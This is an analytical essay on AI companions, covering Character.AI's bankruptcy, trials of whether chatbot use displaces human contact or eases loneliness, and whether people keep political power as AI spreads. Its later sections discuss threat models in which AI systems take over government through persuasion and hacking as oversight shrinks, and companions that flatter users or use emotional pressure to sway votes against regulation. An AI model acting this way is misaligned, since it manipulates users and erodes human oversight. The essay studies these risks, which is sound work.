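Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that the service would close if nobody bought it. The announcement also named "a safe and engaging experience" as a top priority, but didn't explain what the company would do when safety and engagement conflict.

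The first bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs, offered $10 million. It was formed one day before Character.AI chose it, and the judge made Character.AI reveal that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind it. The deal depended on transferring users' chats without asking for their consent again (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C. objected. By their count, the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. They also argued that the company had promised never to sell users' data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

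Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says this is not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep running the service. Adults' accounts and chats will transfer, but minors' accounts and data will not. A court hearing on the sale is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

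Deleting the chats would protect users from a buyer they never chose. But an adult who has talked to the same character for two years could feel they had lost a friend, because the chat history is a large part of what makes it that character.

Koebler sees the bankruptcy as evidence that the economics of AI don't work. The filings partly support him, because the company described its business as unsustainable even without its legal problems. It took in $5.3 million in August, or 44 cents per monthly user, and lost $8 million to $9 million a month. Cheaper AI alone would not have saved it, because it would have lost $1 million to $2 million a month even with free computing.

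But the failure is weak evidence of low demand for AI companions. Character.AI had millions of users, and its subscription revenue had more than quadrupled since January 2024. PYMNTS reports that companion apps earned $150 million on mobile in the first quarter of 2026, over twelve times what they earned in the same quarter of 2023. Character.AI's problem was earning too little from its users, many of whom presumably paid nothing. A company that already earns money from a general-purpose assistant could add companionship as a feature, as xAI has done with the flirtatious characters in its Grok app. If dedicated apps fail and their users move to such assistants, the share of social time people spend with AI may hardly change.

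### When a companion disappears

Users can lose a companion even if the company survives. De Freitas and colleagues recount that some Replika users reacted with something like grief when the app removed erotic roleplay. Some ChatGPT users mourned GPT-4o when OpenAI replaced it in the main app. In Japan, owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO, a much simpler machine, held mourning ceremonies after Sony stopped repairing it.

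*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests that suddenly losing a companion could also cause depression or, for people who rely on it for support, contribute to suicide. These are hypotheses, and nobody has established how common or lasting such effects are. The paper proposes insurance that would pay to keep a service running, or contracts that would force a failing company to publish its code. Character.AI lets people export their data, but they would still need a model to continue their conversations.

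The closure of a companion service could also make the AI share a misleading guide to how someone is doing. A woman who spends an hour a day with an AI companion and 15 minutes with people has an AI share of 80%. If the service closes, her share falls to zero, but her total social time falls from 75 minutes to 15. She might then call her friends more often or download another app.

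## Does time with AI reduce contact with people or ease loneliness?

AI use probably reduces contact with people a little. Talking to an AI companion usually makes people feel less lonely for a short while, but the relief did not last in most of the longer trials.

Displacement affects the AI share much more for heavy users than for light ones. Suppose someone has an hour of human company a day and loses d minutes of it for every minute they spend with an AI companion. If they spend A minutes with the companion, then

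AI share = A / (A + 60 − dA)

| Effect of each minute with AI on time with people | AI share at 10 minutes a day | At 30 minutes | At 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a quarter of a minute (d = −0.25) | 14% | 31% | 44% |
| None (d = 0) | 14% | 33% | 50% |
| Removes a quarter of a minute (d = 0.25) | 15% | 36% | 57% |
| Removes half a minute (d = 0.5) | 15% | 40% | 67% |
| Removes a minute (d = 1) | 17% | 50% | 100% |

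At ten minutes a day, the share stays between 14% and 17% across the table. At an hour a day, it is 44% if the companion leads the person to spend more time with other people, and 100% if every minute with it replaces a minute with someone else. None of the trials below measured d in minutes, but some give evidence on whether it is above zero.

### Taking AI away

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 306 of 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319, the control group, to stop for one day. Asking the control group to stop for a day made the two groups' expectations more alike and gave fewer people a reason to drop out. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

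Loneliness fell further in the two-week group, by 0.10 standard deviations (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). A fall of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference between the groups was 0.16 standard deviations (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). Emotional state and general well-being did not change measurably at either time.

The two-week group also met more people in person (β = 0.18, p = 0.02). Time spent socialising rose more in this group too, but the average difference over the whole period could have been due to chance (β = 0.13, p = 0.08). The gap clearly widened over time, by 0.024 standard deviations a day, or about 0.3 over two weeks. People may therefore need some time to replace AI use with socialising.

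The participants used AI mostly for tasks, and 84% named productivity as their most frequent purpose, so the ban mainly took away a tool rather than a companion. Afterwards the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed. About 42% of the answers described an improvement, about as many described little or no change, and 9% described a mixed or negative change. In 19% of the answers, people said they had sought out more interaction, for instance by staying longer in a conversation. In 8%, they said they had asked another person for help they would normally have got from AI, for example by asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas.

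Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI assistants remove many small occasions for talking, because asking an AI is easier than troubling someone. When a son phones his mother for a recipe, for example, she will probably also ask how he is. The answers support this, though 8% is only about 20 people, so it can hardly be the whole explanation. Others said they had more free time or fewer distractions, or felt more present when they talked with people.

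Those who gave up AI saw more people, and their working hours did not change measurably. If AI had been helping their social lives by saving them time, we would expect them to have worked longer and socialised less.

Loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but the time they normally spent on AI each day made no difference. If the benefit came only from the hours the ban freed up, heavy users should have gained the most. The result fits better with a slow change of habit, in which people who have had an AI assistant for years ask each other for less.

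The trial has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness and contact. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, compared with $5.71 for the control group. In the control group, 26% dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If the people who left the control group had the busiest social lives, the group would look lonelier than it was. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar results. About a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had used AI during the ban, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

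Using AI for tasks can raise AI's share of people's social time even if they spend no more time with AI for company, because it can reduce their time with other people. Someone who spends one minute a day with AI for company and an hour with people has an AI share of 1.6%. If using AI for tasks reduces their conversation with people by ten minutes, the share rises to 2%. This change is small, but it could affect everyone who uses an assistant at work, including people who would never want an AI friend.

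### Asking people to talk to AI

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a large sample of French adults to talk to an AI tool of their choice about personal matters at least once a day for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The group that talked to AI ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the sample size as 12,365 and reports that this group also spent less time in person with friends and family. Participants still rated the AI conversations as pleasant.

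Before the trial began, the researchers set out opposite predictions in their analysis plan, Fréget, Reshef and Senik's *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). Talking to AI might help people cope and so make them more sociable, or it might become a comfortable alternative to other people. The researchers measured contact fairly concretely, by asking participants to count the lunches and dinners they had eaten alone in the past week, and their meetings with friends or relatives from outside the household.

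A brief chat takes much less time than a dinner, so if it made people eat alone more often, it probably did so by changing what they felt like doing. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI may sometimes reinforce a grievance or prolong brooding, leaving someone slightly less inclined to go out or call anyone. For example, a woman who complains to a chatbot about her sister, and is told she is right, may put off seeing her. In that case d could be well above 1, because ten minutes with AI would have displaced an evening with a person.

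The effects could still be very small. The researchers planned for about 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which most people would never notice. It is also unclear how much of the harm came from AI, because being told to discuss personal matters every day for a month may make people dwell on their problems whoever they talk to. A third group that wrote about personal matters in a diary would have helped to separate the effect of AI from the effect of focusing on personal matters.

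Even so, this trial and the one by Zhao and colleagues are the best evidence on displacement, because their results are consistent. One found that people who gave up AI saw more of others, and the other found that people who talked to it more saw less of others.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial mentioned earlier. For four weeks, participants used ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The researchers also assigned them to personal conversations, non-personal conversations or a free choice of topic, which made nine conditions.

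The study measured socialising with the six-question Lubben scale, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the same research. Respondents say how many relatives and friends they hear from at least once a month, can confide in and can call on for help. The scale is a reasonable measure of how many people someone can rely on, but a poor measure of time spent socialising, because someone who goes from seeing a friend every week to once a month would give the same answers.

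By the end of the four weeks, participants were on average less lonely and socialised slightly less. But everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so nobody can tell whether it caused either change. Fang told AI Frontiers that future studies could benefit from a control group without AI.

Heavier users were lonelier, the finding that attracted the most attention, and they also socialised less. The researchers had not assigned people to heavy or light use, so these are correlations, even though the data came from an experiment. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, think distress probably led to heavy use rather than the reverse. They also point out that the effects were small and the average participant used ChatGPT for only 5.32 minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes.

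Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, so they compared people who began at about the same level. This weakens one of Ophir and colleagues' statistical objections, that the analysis should have modelled the change in each person's loneliness because a very lonely person who improves may still end up lonelier than everyone else. Modelling the change while keeping the adjustment gives exactly the same estimate for the effect of use. Reverse causation is still possible, because someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for loneliness in the first week can't account for that.

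The low use matters more, because even if every minute with ChatGPT had replaced a minute with someone else, the average participant would have lost only about five minutes of company a day, which the Lubben scale would hardly have detected. The trial is therefore equally weak evidence for and against the claim that AI displaces time with people. Ophir and colleagues also accept that it is weak evidence against displacement, and warn against treating the lack of clear harm as proof of safety.

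### Following people for a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed 2,149 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months. Participants used chatbots as they pleased.

The two found influence in both directions, but on different measures. An increase in someone's use of chatbots for company predicted an increase in loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a fall in connection.

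Perhaps chatbots affect how lonely someone feels this month without changing their relationships, at least within a year. But the analysis was exploratory. The researchers did not commit in advance to one measure and one test, and a pattern that changes with the measure may not appear again in new data. Folk and Dunn advise against strong conclusions. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, they suspect that easy conversations with AI crowd out more rewarding ones with people. Both of their measures, though, concern how connected people feel, not how often they see anyone.

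This is still better evidence than a one-time survey. *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) describes a Hamburg study of nearly 3,300 adults. People who regularly chatted with AI about everyday life were lonelier and more isolated than those who didn't, especially among men and the young. But lonely people are more interested in AI company, as discussed earlier, and that alone could produce this result.

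*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matches people who took up companions with similar people who did not, and compares how the two groups' language changed. Companion users wrote more about other people, but also expressed more loneliness and more suicidal thoughts. Matching can only account for differences the researchers can observe. Someone who loses a job and downloads a companion app in the same week may then write about loneliness caused by the job loss, not the app.

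### Relief after a conversation

The best-known evidence in favour of companions is De Freitas and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). In one experiment, a single conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person did, and more than watching YouTube. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* gives the conversation's length as 15 minutes. People also underestimated how much the companion would help. Another experiment in the paper suggests that the chatbot's skill and the user's feeling of being heard both contribute to the relief.

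The same team then followed people for a week. Participants who used the companion were less lonely after each daily session than before it, and on four of the seven days they were also significantly less lonely than the control group. But loneliness gradually fell in the control group too, so some of the improvement over the week was not due to the companion. Without a control group, all of it would have looked like the companion's effect.

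That is a reason for caution about a New York pilot programme, reported by Osmonbekov, in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and their loneliness declined. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, said this kind of relief can't replace relationships but is "not nothing". For an 85-year-old man who can't easily leave home, an hour of feeling better every evening may be worth having even if he is just as lonely the next morning.

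#### A chatbot against a stranger

Li and colleagues, in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, tested whether the relief builds up. They assigned 296 first-semester university students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a randomly chosen fellow student, text a chatbot designed to be an ideal friend, or write a one-sentence journal entry.

Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot improved students' mood, but after two weeks it had done no more for their loneliness than the journal. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students were more likely to respond with care when they were talking to a person. Li thinks that people may need to give support as well as receive it, because this makes them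 feel that they matter. If that is right, a more attentive companion won't ease loneliness as well as a person does. One that convincingly needed its user might, but it would be an alarming product to build.

The comparison was somewhat biased against the chatbot. The students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on attachment to companions, notes that it is also unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. If it did not, it would have been a poor substitute for a friend.

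The students' behavior after the study may matter more for the AI share than their loneliness scores. PsyPost reports that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details, while very few in the chatbot group kept talking to the chatbot. Texting a stranger can lead to lunch and later to meeting the stranger's friends, whereas the two weeks with a chatbot led to no new human contact.

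#### Trials of Replika

Trials of Replika, a chatbot people use specifically as a companion, have had mixed results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for 21 days, and found no significant overall change in social health. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a trial with 120 severely lonely college students in which those who used Replika became less lonely.

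The second group had more room to improve. They also followed a detailed plan that included sharing their emotional state, taking psychological assessments and getting help with their studies. This is closer to a self-help course than to ordinary use of a companion app, so the result shows what a companion might do as part of a programme but may not apply to someone who simply downloads one.

### Confiding in an AI

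In the survey of Character.AI users described earlier, people who used the service mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users (β = −0.48; Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*). The difference was larger among those who confided more in their chatbots and those who used them more intensively. Confiding in another person, by contrast, usually brings the two closer and makes both feel better. More intensive use in general went with higher well-being, though, and people who spend hours on adventure stories with invented characters seem to be doing fine.

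According to Stanford HAI, the researchers' explanations include that a chatbot has no private life to share in return, that it may respond badly to serious distress, and that its makers designed it to keep the conversation going. Yutong Zhang compares AI companionship to a snack, which satisfies someone briefly without nourishing them.

A simpler explanation is that people with more problems confide more. A student who is being bullied has low well-being and a lot to tell a chatbot, even if the chatbot does her no harm. Stanford's announcement, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), says that users with few offline ties felt lonelier after seeking support from chatbots, but a one-off survey can't show that their loneliness increased afterward.

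Zhang and colleagues also used the survey to test whether companions make up for a small social circle. Users with fewer close ties had lower well-being. The researchers found no evidence that using a chatbot for companionship weakened or strengthened that link.

### Attachment over four weeks

The British trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, gives stronger evidence on what happens as people get to know an AI. The researchers found a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behavior. They added or subtracted exact amounts of this pattern, a technique called steering, to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. The adults in the British survey described earlier each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday,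 about either personal matters or British politics.

At first people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Their sense that the AI understood them also faded. But sadness at the end of conversations grew from week to week, and faster with the warmer versions. Warmer AI also raised people's inclination to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points.

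Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, which also happens with some addictions. About 23% of participants showed the pattern. Most of them would have shown it with a colder AI too, since switching from a cold AI to a warm one produced only one extra case for every 23 people. Switching from a cold AI and political conversations to a warm AI and personal ones produced one extra case for every 11. The effect was strongest at moderate warmth, and people reacted against the warmest version. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly colder than the level that produced the most attachment, so making an assistant a little warmer would probably increase attachment.

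Whether the AI was warm or cold had no measurable effect on people's social lives or loneliness. On a combined score for both, the two versions differed by 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10. That rules out a large difference between warm and cold AI after four weeks of light use. The study didn't measure the effect of AI compared with no AI, because all of these participants talked to one. The researchers also fixed the length of the conversations, so someone who had become attached could not show it by talking longer.

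### Why the results differ

| Study | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI | one day without AI | more people met in person, less loneliness |
| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days of personal AI conversations | usual behaviour | more dinners alone, more loneliness |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | other forms of ChatGPT | no estimate of AI against no AI |
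| Folk and Dunn | 12 months, no assignment | the same people over time | influence in both directions, on different measures |
| De Freitas and colleagues | one week | a control group | less loneliness after sessions on most days |
| Li and colleagues | two weeks | a fellow student or a journal | only the fellow student helped |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | warmer or colder AI | more attachment, no change in social health |

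Much of the disagreement comes from when researchers asked about loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues asked just after a conversation, while Fréget and colleagues asked at the end of a month. Both results can be true of the same person. A man who talks to an AI companion each night might feel better for an hour afterward and, because he feels better, not call his brother. After a month of this, he could be lonelier than when he started.

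The results depend just as much on what the companion is compared with. A companion seems helpful when the alternative is an evening of YouTube, but not when it is talking to a fellow student. The relevant comparison is with what the person would otherwise have done, which differs between a widower who lives alone and a first-year student in a hall of residence. For predicting the AI share of social time, the most useful comparison is with people's ordinary lives, which is why the French trial is valuable.

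The kind of user explains less than one might expect. Most of the students in Li and colleagues' study were not very lonely to begin with, but texting a person still reduced loneliness in the same group, so there was room for a chatbot to reduce it too.

The results of two trials are harder to reconcile. French adults who talked to AI about personal matters for a month became more depressed than those who carried on as usual. British adults who did much the same had about the same emotional health afterward as people who had talked to the AI only once. In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to those two groups, so that comparison is weaker. The French participants also chose their own tools and could talk for as long as they liked, so a few very long conversations might account for the harm. Or the effects may be small enough to show up in one trial but not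 another.

### Heavy use, long use and whole communities

The trials mostly study light users, while a high AI share would come mostly from heavy ones. Someone who spends five to ten minutes a day with an AI and an hour with people has an AI share of 8% to 14%. Someone who spends three hours a day with a romantic partner on Character.AI could lose far more human company per minute of use than a light user, because she has no television time left to give up, or far less, because she had little company to lose. Researchers could find out which by paying heavy users of companion apps to stop for a month and recording their days in a time diary. Diaries would measure d directly, unlike counts of friends or social support scores.

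None of the large trials lasted more than four weeks, which is too short to show whether people lose the habit or skill of making friends, or whether a teenager with an AI girlfriend at 15 looks for a human one at 20. Four weeks may also exaggerate some effects, since the novelty of a warm AI wore off within a month in the British trial. Randomly assigning people to have an AI partner for five years would be neither ethical nor practical. Repeating the French experiment each year with the same people would be easier, but many of them would stop following the instructions, and control groups will be harder to find as more people use AI.

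These trials also assigned individuals, most of whom don't know each other, so they don't measure the effects on other people. If a woman who has given up AI phones a friend, the friend gets more company too, but the friend isn't in the data. If the whole town gave up AI, she would receive extra calls as well as make them, and the gain in contact could be up to twice what the trial measured. If the whole town took up AI companions, the loss of contact could likewise be larger than a trial would measure, even before any clubs or cafés closed.

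A university could test this by offering a free AI companion in a randomly chosen half of its halls of residence and recording how much time all the residents spend together. The students who never use the app would be the most informative, because any drop in the time they spend with others would have to come from other people's use. The study would need dozens of halls to give a clear answer, because students in the same hall affect each other so much that each hall counts for little more than one observation.

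## Will people keep the political power to decide?

People in established democracies will probably keep enough political power to limit AI companions for at least the next decade or two. After that, much depends on whether states still need their citizens once AI can do most work. Before then, voters may fail to agree on a limit, and AI companions could change what voters want.

Some of the choice has to be political. If AI companions replace a town's social life, one woman can't restore it by deleting her app, because her friends will still be at home with theirs.

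The argument that people can choose the AI share has three premises:

1. Humans hold the votes, public offices, property and legal rights.
2. They can keep these after AI outperforms them at work.
3. People who hold them can protect human society and decide how far AI enters it.

The first premise is true today, and most of the dispute is about the second. The third is more complicated than it looks, because people with power still have to agree on what to do and enforce it.

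Ngo himself is more doubtful that people will keep power. He told Hsu that biological humans won't be in charge forever. He can also imagine a future in which most people live much as they do now but have far less power. They would be well behind the technological frontier, and their labour would hardly matter to the world economy. But another of his ideas supports the second premise.

### Income from social position

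Ngo calls an economy "sociopolitical" if people earn money mainly through their social ties, political ties and identity, rather than through the work they do. His examples include jobs that the law requires, government contracts that are hard to change, and subsidies for established companies. He also includes judges, police officers and some of what lawyers do. He suspects that Google would dismiss at least half its staff if it could do so without hurting morale. He expects this part of the economy to grow gradually as AI takes over other work.

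If he is right, AI could write better judgments than a judge without taking her job, because the law would still require a human. Judges and lawyers can also vote and lobby to keep such laws. People's political power would then protect their incomes, which would give them the time and money to defend that power.

Ngo says he has no hard numbers on how many jobs are like this. The protection also favours people who already have a position and does little for a school leaver whom nobody will hire. And someone can keep an office without making the decisions, as a minister might if AI systems wrote every option she saw.

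Ngo described something close to this when asked on the same podcast for a plausible disaster. In his scenario, a bitter conflict inside the United States or China leads people to deploy AI throughout the government. The AI systems come to control most important policies in practice, partly because they are good at persuasion and hacking. Human oversight shrinks gradually, and there may be no single moment when humanity loses control.

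Under such a government, a law on AI companions might achieve little. Suppose a parliament limits how long companions can talk to children, and AI systems draft the detailed rules, inspect the apps and report on compliance. Ministers might have no independent way to check whether the law was working.

### Would states still need their citizens?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power even if no AI system ever tries to seize it. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without them. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If AI does all this work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed,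 and Kulveit and colleagues expect their deliberate influence to weaken as a result.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, told Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries "because they've needed us". Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger armies and more productive economies. Without that advantage, he thinks, any party in office would face pressure from foreign rivals to disempower its population. Voters could keep electing politicians who promised to protect human jobs, but those politicians would have no workable way to slow automation.

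Wiblin pointed out that people without jobs would also have more time for politics than ever, and AI to help them. Duvenaud replied that this is why governments would crack down. A state can tolerate protests when most people have to go to work the next day, but perhaps not when 30% or 40% of the population could block roads all week.

Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse*. Governments that live on oil revenue often neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them, and a government that lived on AI revenue could do the same. They also give an older example of military technology changing who had power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons and dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power spread more widely. Armies of AI-controlled weapons would be more like bronze, since a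 few people could control them.

*The Intelligence Curse* argues that political power would still matter even if AI made everyone rich, because neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural stopping point, and people without power should worry about how long their comfort will last.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely such an outcome is. Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70–80%, a figure that includes other AI disasters. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores the possibility that AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but calls it a tail risk, meaning unlikely but very bad.

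### Ownership

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson replies that somebody will own the machines even if nobody earns a wage. If AI systems can't own property, all the income they produce goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson also expects people to notice a gradual loss of power and respond to it, with help from AI.

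Duvenaud doubts that ownership is enough. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created. But he accepts that he has no decisive argument against people living off their property indefinitely.

Property rights are also only as secure as the state that enforces them. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments or state payments can't. People would therefore become more dependent on the government while it had less need of them.

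Davidson's reply gives good reason to think that some humans will keep power, but much less reason to think that the average person will. He thinks the more likely danger is that a small number of owners, executives and officials end up with most of it. A few hundred people might then decide for everyone else how far AI enters social life. If they also owned the companion companies, they would have an interest in a high AI share.

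### Votes and constitutions

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the best reason to think ordinary people could keep power without being economically useful. It draws on selectorate theory, a model in which leaders mainly want to stay in office and must please the winning coalition, the people whose support keeps them there.

Suppose a government has revenue R and a winning coalition of W people. It can pay each of them R/W, or spend the money on a public good worth v to each person. The public good wins more support when

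v > R/W

A leader who has $1 trillion to spend and needs the support of a thousand generals and tycoons can give each of them $1 billion, which is more than any public good would be worth to them. If the leader instead needs the support of 100 million voters, the same money comes to only $10,000 each, so it is better spent on a public good worth $15,000 to each voter. Limits on AI companions could be such a public good if they kept clubs and friendships going for everyone.

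The formula doesn't require voters to work. A pensioner's vote counts as much as an engineer's, and politicians court pensioners. If AI produced all the revenue, leaders would still have to please a large coalition, as long as elections still decided who governed.

Goldstein and Salib also use a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson about why elites share power. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich can offer them money, but the poor know that the payments may stop once the danger passes. Giving them the vote makes the promise of continued money believable, because taking the vote away requires broad consent or a coup.

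The theory also implies that elites would have less reason to respect the vote if AI-controlled police and soldiers made revolt hopeless. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology might also give citizens more powerful weapons, and that AI systems with goals of their own might demand a share of the wealth. Neither reply is very comforting, because a society in which ordinary people can threaten mass destruction may not last long, and AI systems could bargain for themselves without helping anyone else.

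Constitutional limits could protect the vote by keeping any one person or institution from controlling all the AI. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on AI and democracy, attributes the survival of the United States to its checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents. By the same reasoning, a well-behaved AI model can't replace the democratic process, and developers would have to build the distribution of power into AI systems from the start.

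The history of oil gives this idea some support. Norway already had a stable democracy and a capable civil service when it became rich in oil, and it kept both. Botswana, Canada and Australia have also done well with plentiful resources. So institutions that are strong before the money arrives may survive it. But Norway still needed its people to teach, nurse, police and fight, which oil can't do, and there has not yet been a democracy that needed its citizens only as voters.

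Established democracies therefore have a good chance of passing laws about AI companions while they still depend on human workers and soldiers. Duvenaud's argument about rivalry between states is also relatively weak for companions. Restricting AI romance would lose a country a little revenue and give its rivals no military advantage, whereas giving up AI in its army or factories could leave it badly behind. But many people find company in the same general-purpose assistants they use for work, so a clumsy restriction could do much more harm.

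### Can companions persuade voters?

AI companions could weaken people's political power by influencing how they vote. Experiments show that a single conversation with a chatbot can shift political opinions. In the largest experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message by the same model. The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. In follow-ups a month after some of the conversations, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

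Elections are harder to influence. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before the 2024 American presidential election. A chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points. The American shift was presumably smaller because voters there had already heard so much about both candidates.

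*Extreme power concentration*, an essay on how AI might concentrate power, cites a British government study in which AI models were more persuasive than expert canvassers. The essay adds that it would be particularly worrying if relationships between people and AI became normal.

None of these experiments tested a companion that someone had known for two years. Such a companion might be more persuasive because the user trusts it and talks to it every day, but the effects of affection and repetition remain untested. Knowing a user's secrets may matter less than one would expect, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point on average. Giving people many factual claims helped most, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

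Even a small effect could decide a close election. If 10% of voters talked to an AI companion every day and it changed the vote of one in twenty of them, half a percent of the electorate would switch sides. That would change the gap between two candidates by one percentage point.

An AI companion wouldn't need clever arguments to turn its user against a law on companions. It could say that it might disappear if the law passed, which might be true. De Freitas and colleagues found emotional pressure in many companions' replies to a simple goodbye, so some companions could plausibly use it to influence a vote. Outsiders would struggle to detect this pressure because the conversations are private and each user would hear something slightly different.

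Users could ask another AI for a second opinion, and Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. This would help people who want honest advice, but in the most convincing version of gradual disempowerment Davidson could construct, many people stop wanting it. They choose AI products that flatter them and play down distant risks, and they treat warnings from others as attacks on their status. People already choose news this way, so an honest AI might sell poorly among the people who most need it.

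### Fewer people to organise with

Companions could also weaken people's political power without discussing politics. People often join a campaign because someone they know asks them to. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Those who went had more close ties to other volunteers than those who withdrew, though both groups believed in the cause.

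Friends also affect whether people do something as easy as voting. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012), Bond and colleagues showed Facebook users a reminder to vote on the day of the 2010 American congressional elections. The reminder raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points when it included pictures of friends who said they had voted, but had no measurable effect without them.

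If AI companions reduce contact between people, campaigns may find it harder to recruit. The trials in which people gave up AI or talked to it more suggest that light users lose little contact, but they did not measure political activity. Many friendships also have nothing to do with politics, so people can spend less time with friends without organising less. The disappearance of clubs, unions and congregations is a larger danger, because people who disagree about other things get used to acting together there.

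Companions might also make people less inclined to protest. Duvenaud worries about millions of unemployed people with time to agitate, but many of them might spend that time at home with an AI they like. A government that feared unrest would then have a reason to leave companions unregulated, or even to pay for them.

### Users who defend their companions

Some users have already organised to protect their companions. In February 2023 Luka, which makes Replika, removed the erotic roleplay that many subscribers had paid for. Users filled the app's Reddit forum with complaints, and its moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. In late March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

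OpenAI met similar resistance when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. Many who complained described GPT-4o as a friend or said it had helped them through a bad time. Within about a day, the company promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite more protests, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could be several hundred thousand people.

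These protests show that users can change a company's decision quickly, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence that people can change a government's decision, because governments don't lose revenue when subscribers leave. GPT-4o's final removal also suggests that a small group of users can lose once its business no longer matters to the company.

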